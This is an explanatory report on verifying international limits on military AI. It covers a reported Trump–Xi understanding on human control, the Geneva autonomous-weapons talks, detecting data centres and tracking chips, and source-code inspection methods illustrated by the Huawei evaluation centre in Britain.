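# Verifying Limits on Military AI: Access to Code, Training Data and Logs, and the Question of Trust

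## What does it mean to verify a limit on AI?

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of what the public knows about the agreement comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. He said both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.

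Each country would need a way to check whether the other had broken a promise of this kind. Arms-control specialists call this checking verification. They have decades of practice verifying limits on nuclear missiles, but mostly proposals for verifying limits on AI.

The Shenzhen promise would be hard to check even with perfect access, because its wording is loose. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and of a bar on autonomy in "major military actions". The first rule would cover far more than the second, since an army makes thousands of decisions a day but launches few major operations. The Chinese account is broader still and doesn't mention military operations. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI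 "remains under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained in public how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy. Trump and Xi had at least agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

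On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a much larger group of states ended a review conference in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). These states are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once a human activates it, picks a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike.

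The conference did not decide whether the accord will be legally binding. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The month before, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objector can block a text, and that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Russia led the opposition. The American delegation also held back from a binding treaty, though it mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian.

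The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) is a draft of what an accord might contain. Under it, states should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. States could choose to tell each other how they conduct the legal reviews, but the draft has no clause that would let one state, or an international body, inspect another state's systems.

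The group adopted a final version on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for delegates a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The summary covers a definition, the applicable law, human control, the reduction of risks, and responsibility, but not inspection. Austria's delegate complained at the session that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate argued that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. If that view wins, inspectors would have no common standard to check against, because each state could set its own.

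The Geneva talks deal with what a weapon does after someone has switched it on, while the Shenzhen understanding of the same week, at least in Bessent's version, deals with the decision to launch an operation. A general who personally orders an attack by a thousand drones, each of which then finds its own targets, has arguably kept the Shenzhen promise while using the weapons that worry the delegates in Geneva.

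### Monitoring, verification, compliance, enforcement

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopts that definition and warns that computer scientists use the same word to mean checking that software behaves as expected. A drone's software may work exactly as its engineers intended and still do something a treaty prohibits.

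Monitoring means gathering the data used to judge compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* sharply separates monitoring from verification, which it defines as the judgement itself, made at the political level. UNIDIR's definition of verification includes both. The wider definition suits AI better because much of the difficulty is in getting any useful data at all.

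Compliance means that a state's conduct matches its obligation, and enforcement is whatever other states do to return a violator to compliance. Suppose State A's satellites record State B's drones crossing a border at night, which is monitoring. A's analysts then obtain the command records, compare the times, and conclude that software ordered the attack before any officer had seen the plan. Once A's government accepts that conclusion, verification has produced a finding of non-compliance. A is enforcing the limit if it then imposes sanctions until B changes its command system.

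In practice, getting from data to a finding is rarely so simple. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) examines how the parties to three nuclear and missile treaties dealt with suspected violations. Success often depended more on politics than on technique. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a verification regime must also define its terms and set out what each party has to do, and it is a common misperception that such a regime consists only of technical provisions for inspections. By that standard, the Shenzhen understanding has a problem that sensors cannot fix, because nobody has defined "major".

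States sometimes accept limits they cannot check. According to the same journal, the US Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had looked hard to verify throughout the negotiations. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms (whose later successor, New START, expired in February 2026), by contrast, had an elaborate verification regime, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes as a way to build confidence in compliance. Confidence is a matter of degree, so negotiators have to decide how much is enough.

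### How good does a check have to be?

The usual answer comes from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense. In a statement that Mittelsteadt quotes, Nitze says the aim of effective verification is that if the other side exceeds a treaty's limits in a "militarily significant way", a country can "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit.

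Under this standard, verification can miss minor violations, and even the early stages of a serious one, as long as someone notices before the violator benefits. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, for example, plainly broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences but added little to the Soviet Union's ability to shoot down American missiles. Under Nitze's standard, missing that radar would be a smaller failure than missing a secret nationwide missile shield, while a demand for certainty would treat the two failures as equal.

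Inspections that miss most violations can still be good enough if a state has to cheat many times to gain a real advantage. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching each forbidden act, independently of the others. A state that cheats once has a 90 percent chance of getting away with it. But if it has to cheat twenty times, its chance of escaping every time is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent, so the inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of catching it at least once.

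The standard is therefore harder to meet when a single violation can be decisive than when violations have to accumulate. An unapproved military operation may well be decisive on its own, and could be over within an hour. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, which gives inspectors time, but the owner can copy and hide the finished model file. Detecting a violation of a training rule "in time" therefore probably means detecting it before the run ends.

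Mittelsteadt adds a second aim, which is to discourage cheating. A check that falls short of Nitze's standard can still help if a potential cheat cannot be sure of escaping detection. This matters most when detection comes late. An inspector who reads the records a week after an attack cannot undo it, but a commander who expects the records to be read may hesitate to order it. Mittelsteadt still assumes that a state with enough will and money could find a way to deceive inspectors.

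A harder problem for AI is deciding what counts as "militarily significant". Negotiators can count missiles and argue about how many extra ones would matter, but they have no agreed way to judge how much extra computing, or how many decisions left to software, would give a state a real advantage. Until they have one, two governments could accept Nitze's standard and still disagree about whether an inspection scheme meets it.

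### What there is to inspect

An air force might use an AI system to help plan strikes. The system takes in pictures from drones, picks out possible targets and recommends an attack to an officer.

Part of this system is source code, the instructions that programmers write and other programmers can read. It fetches the pictures, displays the recommendation and, if the designers wanted a human in charge, holds back the launch order until the officer presses a button.

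The ability to recognise a target comes from a model, which is separate from the source code. A model is in effect a very large formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them. The computer takes in a picture as a list of numbers and combines these with the weights by multiplying and adding. This produces another list of numbers, which the source code turns into a result such as "tank, 93 percent".

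The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer runs an example from the training data through the formula, compares the result with the right answer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until errors are rare enough. The training code is short compared with the model it produces, and two models with identical code can behave quite differently if they were trained on different data. Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021 that not even the most talented engineers could decipher software made this way.

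All this arithmetic is compute, which engineers measure as a number of operations. For the language models behind today's chatbots, a common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the training data).

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment, roughly two to produce an output and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion word fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Work on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity, so an otherwise invisible activity depends on physical things.

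Finally, operational logs record what a system, its operators or its computers did and when. The strike planner's logs might show that the model recommended an attack at 02:14:07 and that a particular officer approved it at 02:14:31. A data centre's logs record which jobs ran on which chips. Source code determines what gets logged, so a log is no more trustworthy than the software that produced it and the people who control the machine.

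Mittelsteadt describes a military machine as a collection of subsystems for sensing, navigation, targeting, firing and other functions, some of which use AI while others run on conventional software. Similarly, a phone with a voice assistant contains an AI but is not itself one. Whether a drone complies with a rule on human control depends on which subsystem can issue the command to fire, and this isn't visible from outside the drone. Anews notes that in current wars, too, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack.

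### Two sample rules

Whether an inspector needs the code, the weights or the logs depends on the promise. Two sample rules make this concrete.

The use rule is that no major military operation is launched without human approval. It follows Bessent's wording but replaces "involvement" with "approval", because a person who only turned the system on that morning was involved in some sense. Even with this change, an officer could comply by approving everything within two seconds, without exercising much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

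The development rule requires a state to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let others monitor it. It is an example of a limit on what states may build, as opposed to how they may use it. Neither the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, nor the Geneva draft contains anything like this rule, and Trump's hostility to global regulation makes one unlikely soon.

| Evidence | Use rule: human approval of major operations | Development rule: declared and monitored training runs |
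|---|---|---|
| Source code | Shows whether the software can launch without an approval step | Shows how a training run was set up |
| Weights | Bear on the quality of the advice, hardly on who approved | Show the model's size, one input to an estimate of compute |
| Training data | Little direct bearing | Its quantity is the other input to that estimate |
| Compute records | Little direct bearing | Central: chips used, and for how long |
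| Operational logs | Central: who approved what, and when | Data-centre logs show which jobs ran |
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Reveal the operation, seldom who or what ordered it | Reveal large data centres, seldom what they compute |

To check the use rule, an inspector has little need for the weights, which are the part of an AI system that states and companies guard most closely. The inspector needs to see the approval step and a trustworthy record of it, which might amount to a small piece of software and a few lines of log. To check the development rule, an inspector needs a view of chips and data centres but could do without access to the command system. A state might therefore accept one kind of inspection and refuse the other.

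People disagree about whether states would accept inspection of their military AI. Some hold that states must be able to inspect each other's systems before they can trust each other, since a promise that nobody can check gives little reason for trust. Others hold that no state will let inspectors near its military AI until some trust exists, since what they learn could help an enemy.

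## How much can be checked without going inside?

If states could check everything from outside, they would not need to argue about whether trust must come before access. In nuclear arms control, they could check a good deal from outside. They counted missile silos by satellite, and even inspectors on a foreign base could often settle a question without opening anything.

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

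The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off fast neutrons, which pass through the wall of the missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings of both missiles at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. Later inspectors took readings outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the reading.

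Up to ten inspectors spent up to 24 hours on the base, so this was not remote sensing. But they could learn how many warheads a missile carried without learning how the warheads worked. The neutron test was the treaty's only provision that dealt with the nuclear components themselves, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*. Other checks were simpler, such as counting axles, which treaty papers on the website of the Federation of American Scientists list as one way to tell an SS-20 launcher from other launchers.

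*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification works because experts can repeat physical measurements and compare them with an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Nuclear material may also be unusually easy to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation.

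An armed drone gives off no signal that would reveal whether a person or software is making its decisions. As the physicist Altmann (2024) writes in *Verification Is Possible*, the same aircraft can attack under remote control or on its own, and only the control software differs. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because a bomb bay or a weapon mount under the wing is visible from outside. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon. Even reading the software would give only temporary assurance, because the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left.

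A drone's behaviour in combat offers some clues about whether a person controls it. A remote operator has to wait seconds for signals to travel and may need minutes to think, while software can react in a fraction of a second. Altmann suggests treating very fast reactions as grounds for suspicion, along with swarms that split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. The absence of these signs doesn't show that a state is complying, because a programmer could make an autonomous drone wait thirty seconds before firing so that it appears to be under human control.

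### Two variables

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a more general explanation of why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Their first variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The harder this is, the more monitoring states need. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If use is widespread, inspectors will see secrets unrelated to the treaty. Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because states then need intrusive inspections and have the most to lose from them.

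A technology's place on this scale can change. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, in large part because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits that they could check by satellite.

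Biotechnology is at the other end. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand in a plant full of commercial secrets. Daley places the large chip clusters that train advanced AI between missiles and biotechnology. They are big industrial installations, but one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military.

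| Technology | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What outside evidence can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Usually | For a few tasks | Count launchers |
| Biotechnology | Rarely | Throughout medicine and industry | Very little |
| AI chips in data centres | The building shows, its purpose doesn't | Widely, and increasingly | Estimate computing capacity |
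| AI software | Hardly ever | In almost anything with a computer | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail for these reasons, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Regulating behaviour doesn't help much with the use rule, under which a human must approve each major operation, because approval is a behaviour that takes place inside a command post, where outsiders can't easily observe it.

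Their pessimism seems overstated for the development rule, under which states must declare large training runs. That rule applies to civilian and military runs alike, so an inspector only has to find large amounts of computing, without telling the two apart. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) draws a similar distinction between rules for data centres, which could be verifiable within a few years given serious effort, and detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, which face severe political challenges. However, the scheme it proposes for data centres involves monitoring hardware inside the buildings.

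### Looking for data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Five need little or no access: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It calls these "national technical means", an arms-control term for what a state can find out with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The other five depend on inspectors or special features in the chips.

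Satellite images show large data centres well. Analysts look for big halls with flat roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment matters most, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research group Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Photographs from an aeroplane also showed 35 gas turbines there when the company had permits for 15.

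These pictures don't show the chips or what they are computing. According to the same study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and even very large data centres may look too generic to identify if analysts don't already know where they are.

Smaller sites are even harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, enough for some 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity). A site of that size needs cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Recognising a data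 centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

Sites below the limit are big enough to matter. The model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly 40 percent of its rated speed, then 10,000 of them need

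6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 17 days. A thousand chips would need just under six months. A patient state could therefore train this model in a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

Electricity use narrows the search only roughly. A constant load of 10 MW is visible to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a data centre with its own generators may not appear in the grid's records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection. By itself it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of its false alarm rate. Power monitoring may also require some access. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get the grid data by espionage, but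 Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the local utility cooperates, which a rival government could forbid.

### Following the chips

A more promising approach is to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

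Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from outside, has used this method to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one percent of them would be enough for the 17-day training run.

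The owner of a chip may not be its user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a data centre in Nebraska has 237 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. Cloud companies rent out computing power, sometimes under secret agreements, so even a perfect analysis of a building might not reveal who uses it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A cluster could also switch from training a chatbot to training a targeting model without any change visible from outside.

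Customs and bank records can show a sudden rise in chip imports or an unusual purchase, but a state can avoid detection by using shell companies, older chips or domestic production. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may reveal a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using such records, and argues that satellite images and open sources would work especially well if inspectors could then visit suspect sites.

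The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, already works this way. According to Baker, it receives tips from national intelligence agencies and investigates the suspect sites. An earlier version of its system concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

Human sources are probably the best way to learn about software from outside. An engineer could tell a foreign government that a drone has an autonomous mode, which no satellite would show. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. But a weapons engineer in an authoritarian state would take a much greater risk than an American banker, and no government can plan on one coming forward.

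### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Counting a state's chips gives an upper limit on how much training it can do, since total compute cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time available. This is close to what the development rule is meant to control. But the count gives almost no evidence about whether the state follows the use rule, which depends on whether an officer approves each attack or software decides. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, few enough for a drone to carry, so a state with very few chips could still let software decide, and a state with many might not.

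Even for the development rule, compute becomes a worse measure over time, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and the compute needed for a certain military ability halves every year. If training a model with that ability takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today, it will take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is half the threshold, and a state will no longer have to declare the run.

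The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. After four annual halvings, a job that once occupied 10,000 chips would occupy 625 for the same length of time, far below the size that satellites reliably detect. Faster chips make this worse by fitting the same compute into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites would break down before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones. There is also no agreed starting point. The four proposals in their survey that would ban training above a set amount of compute set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

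Developers can also improve a finished model without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each question. Daley makes this point but still considers monitoring training compute defensible for now, because a large run produces evidence before the model is complete.

### What stays hidden

The case for letting inspectors in rests on the questions that outside evidence leaves open. Without access, or an unusually well-placed spy, a state cannot establish:

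- whether a weapon's software can attack without human approval, and whether the owner has changed that software since anyone last examined it;
- who approved a particular attack, when, and on what information;
- whether a data centre is training a model, running one, or doing work unrelated to AI;
- how much compute a training run has used, including any part of it done at other sites;
- who is using the chips, and whether the work is military;
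- what data a model learned from, and what the finished model can do;
- whether a small or well-hidden cluster exists somewhere else, which visits to declared sites would not reveal either, so inspectors would also need the right to visit suspect ones.

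## What would source code and model weights show inspectors?

An inspector has to examine a drone's software to learn whether the drone can attack without human approval, but experts disagree about how much of the software the inspector needs to see. Many think inspectors need full access, according to Mittelsteadt, who cites a 2014 article by Mark Gubrud for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

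A drone runs many programs on connected computers, and any of them might be able to send the command to fire. If inspectors read 95 percent of the code and find nothing wrong, an autonomous attack mode could still be in the other 5 percent. Partial access would then be worth little, because a cheating state would put the attack mode in the code it withheld.

If this view is right, a treaty on armed drones has poor prospects. An air force is unlikely to give a rival the complete software of a combat aircraft. Inspectors who did receive it would face an enormous amount of code, along with machine-learned components that even their makers can't read. Mittelsteadt agrees that verification looks impossible if inspectors must obtain and understand all of the software, and proposes a different approach.

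### Opening the trigger and closing the rest

Most of a drone's subsystems matter to the inspector only if they can send an instruction to the one that releases the weapon. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests examining what the weapon release will obey, and leaving most of the machine closed. The method has four steps:

1. The parties agree which functions a human must control, such as the use of force, and which subsystem carries out each of them.
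2. The owner opens the code or hardware of that subsystem to inspectors. Mittelsteadt calls the open part a "verification zone". Because the owner knows in advance that inspectors will see it, engineers can keep secret technology out of it.
3. The rest of the machine can stay closed, including the operating system, which Mittelsteadt doubts any state would show. These closed parts are "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that they contain AI, whether or not they do.
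4. Inspectors trace every route by which a command can reach the weapon release. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, AI could be giving it, and the drone fails the inspection. If commands can come only through open parts that lead back to a human, the drone passes.

If inspectors get only partial access, a cheating owner can still hide an autonomous mode in the part they can't see. But under the assumption about quarantine zones, nothing in that part can reach the trigger, so the hidden mode would be useless.

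Engineers can separate the zones physically, by not connecting them, or with software. Mittelsteadt's software version is a "checkpoint", a small program that every instruction to the weapon must pass through. It checks where each instruction comes from and blocks those from unauthorised sources. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand fully, though checking every instruction may slow the machine down. A mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block it from sending the command to fire.

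Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the weapon subsystem instead of examining the code. This reveals less about the design, but Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first pass. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and a small drone may not need anything faster.

### The use rule on one drone

In an armed drone flown by remote control, for example, the camera, navigation system and target-recognition model might be in quarantine zones, while the weapon release and its checkpoint are open to inspectors. Inspectors who read the checkpoint's code would find that the recognition model cannot fire the weapon, because the checkpoint accepts a command to fire only if it comes from the radio receiver and carries a valid digital signature from the operator's console.

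The inspectors can also read in the code what the drone does if the operator refuses, doesn't answer in time or loses radio contact. A single line might treat silence as consent after ten seconds, which would break the use rule. No satellite could reveal that line, and an observer might never see the drone act on it before a war. Source code is most useful for questions like this, about what a machine will do in situations that haven't come up yet.

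The method has trouble verifying that a human is at the other end of the radio link, because a valid signature shows only that the message came from a device with the right key, which a computer can hold as easily as a person can. The verification zone therefore has to include the ground station, where inspectors would need to confirm that only a physical button can produce the signature. They would need the logs to check whether an officer pressed that button on a given night.

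The operator also depends on the closed part of the machine, because both the picture on the screen and the label that identifies it as a tank come from quarantine zones. By tracing the command, inspectors can learn who gave it, but little about whether that person had any independent grounds for it.

A centaur checkpoint adds a subtler risk. If the AI supplies the coordinates and the operator gives the command to fire, the coordinates might change in the second before the command, and the drone would strike something that no human chose. The checkpoint would have to tie each approval to one target and cancel the approval if the target changed.

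The larger problem is that the use rule concerns major operations, which inspectors can't assess by examining individual drones. Software could plan an offensive and order it to begin while hundreds of operators each approve their own shots. Every drone would pass inspection even though the state had broken the rule. Inspectors would have to apply the method to the command system, where the "trigger" is an order that can travel through several networks or by telephone. Drawing a zone around such an order is much harder than drawing one around a weapon release.

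Mittelsteadt admits that most existing weapons don't divide neatly into zones, because nobody designed them with checkpoints in mind, and expects states to make the changes gradually as they build new systems. Arms control has moved this slowly before. In 2021 the United States was still making changes required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than two decades after joining it. But a treaty that relied on zones would, for many years, cover only the newest part of an arsenal. Opening the zones would also give a potential attacker some knowledge of the system, which Mittelsteadt treats as a drawback that states would have to weigh.

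### From source code to the program in the machine

Even if inspectors have read and approved the checkpoint's code, they don't know whether the drone runs that code or will still run it next week. They also know very little about how the drone's models have learned to behave, because that depends on the weights rather than the code.

Inspectors who read the source code may still doubt what the drone runs, because computers don't execute source code directly. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that people can hardly read, and the drone carries only the binary. An owner could show inspectors harmless source code and install a binary made from different code.

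Inspectors can use a reproducible build to check that the source code they read is the source of the program installed on the drone. They compile the code themselves, with the same tools and settings as the owner, and compare the result with a copy of the binary from the drone. The two should match bit for bit. Builds from the same source often differ even when no one has tampered with them, for example because some compilers write the build time into the file or arrange its parts in a different order on each run. Engineers have to remove these differences or explain every one. Inspectors must also examine the tools, because a doctored compiler could add an instruction that doesn't appear in the source.

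For the doubt about next week, inspectors can use a hash, the short code that a mathematical function calculates from a file. Mittelsteadt gives the example of a common function, SHA-256, which turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter of Genesis would produce a completely different result. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same one. Nor can anyone feasibly work back from the hash to the file, so an inspector can take the hash home without taking any secrets. On the next visit, the inspector calculates it again, and a mismatch means that somebody has changed the program. (Hashes can also protect the record of an individual attack against later alteration.)

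A mismatch with the approved program doesn't show inspectors what changed. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding a new autonomous mode would both produce a mismatch, so every update calls for another inspection. Even if the software matches, the owner could load a different program after the inspectors leave and restore the approved one before they return.

Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a device that periodically calculates the hash and broadcasts it. The device would need its own access to the memory from which the drone actually runs. If it relied on the drone's software for the hash, a cheat could program the software to supply the approved one. An air force would also be reluctant to have its drones broadcast anything unnecessary in wartime, when the use rule matters most.

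Another of Mittelsteadt's proposals needs no access to the code. Computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation as they work, and a sensor could learn a drone's normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But ageing chips, power lines and jamming equipment alter the radiation, and Mittelsteadt wrote that engineers had not yet studied in depth how well the method would work on machine learning.

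### A decade with Huawei's source code

A British attempt suggests that matching source code to installed software can take years, even when the owner cooperates.

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and broadband networks, and the British government worried about the risks. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the centre worked. Huawei owned it, but the centre's staff of about 40 needed the same clearance as members of the British intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of work. Its head chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the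 accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere.

The centre first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011 but failed because its inspectors didn't have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that the centre "appears" to have received it since 2017. The inspectors had thus spent about six years reading an incomplete copy.

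The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently controlled. A year later the board offered only "limited assurance", because it could not trace the code that inspectors had examined through to the programs in British networks. Whenever Huawei sent a package again, it contained more code than before. Engineers from both sides worked on four products but could build only one of them repeatably. British operators then couldn't install that version, because it depended on other software that didn't fit their networks.

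The main obstacle was Huawei's disorderly build process. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the computers used to compile the software still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different results from the same source. Components with the same version number turned out to differ. The board doubted that Huawei itself understood what went into any given build.

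Treaty inspectors will have trouble treating a mismatch as a sign of cheating, because sloppiness can also cause one, and a state accused of fraud will say that it did. A treaty could remove that excuse by requiring orderly builds from the start.

The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but the HCSEC Oversight Board said the matching was a special project for Britain, not a result of Huawei's ordinary process, and had no confidence that it would last. Frequent changes added to the work, because the centre had to analyse each of the five versions of the same 5G base station that Britain's four mobile operators used in 2019. One repair that year introduced a command that could switch off other protective checks, so inspectors can't approve an update just because its stated purpose is harmless.

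The centre learned far more from reading the code than from matching it. In 2018 it evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. The software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

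Huawei's rules told programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. In some places the programmers wrote the name of the safe function, but an instruction elsewhere in the code replaced it with the unsafe one. An inspector who read only the line that did the copying would have approved it. The board thought that developers might in some cases be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. Someone could use the same trick to hide an autonomous mode, so inspectors need to read everything that can change what a checkpoint does, even when the checkpoint itself is short.

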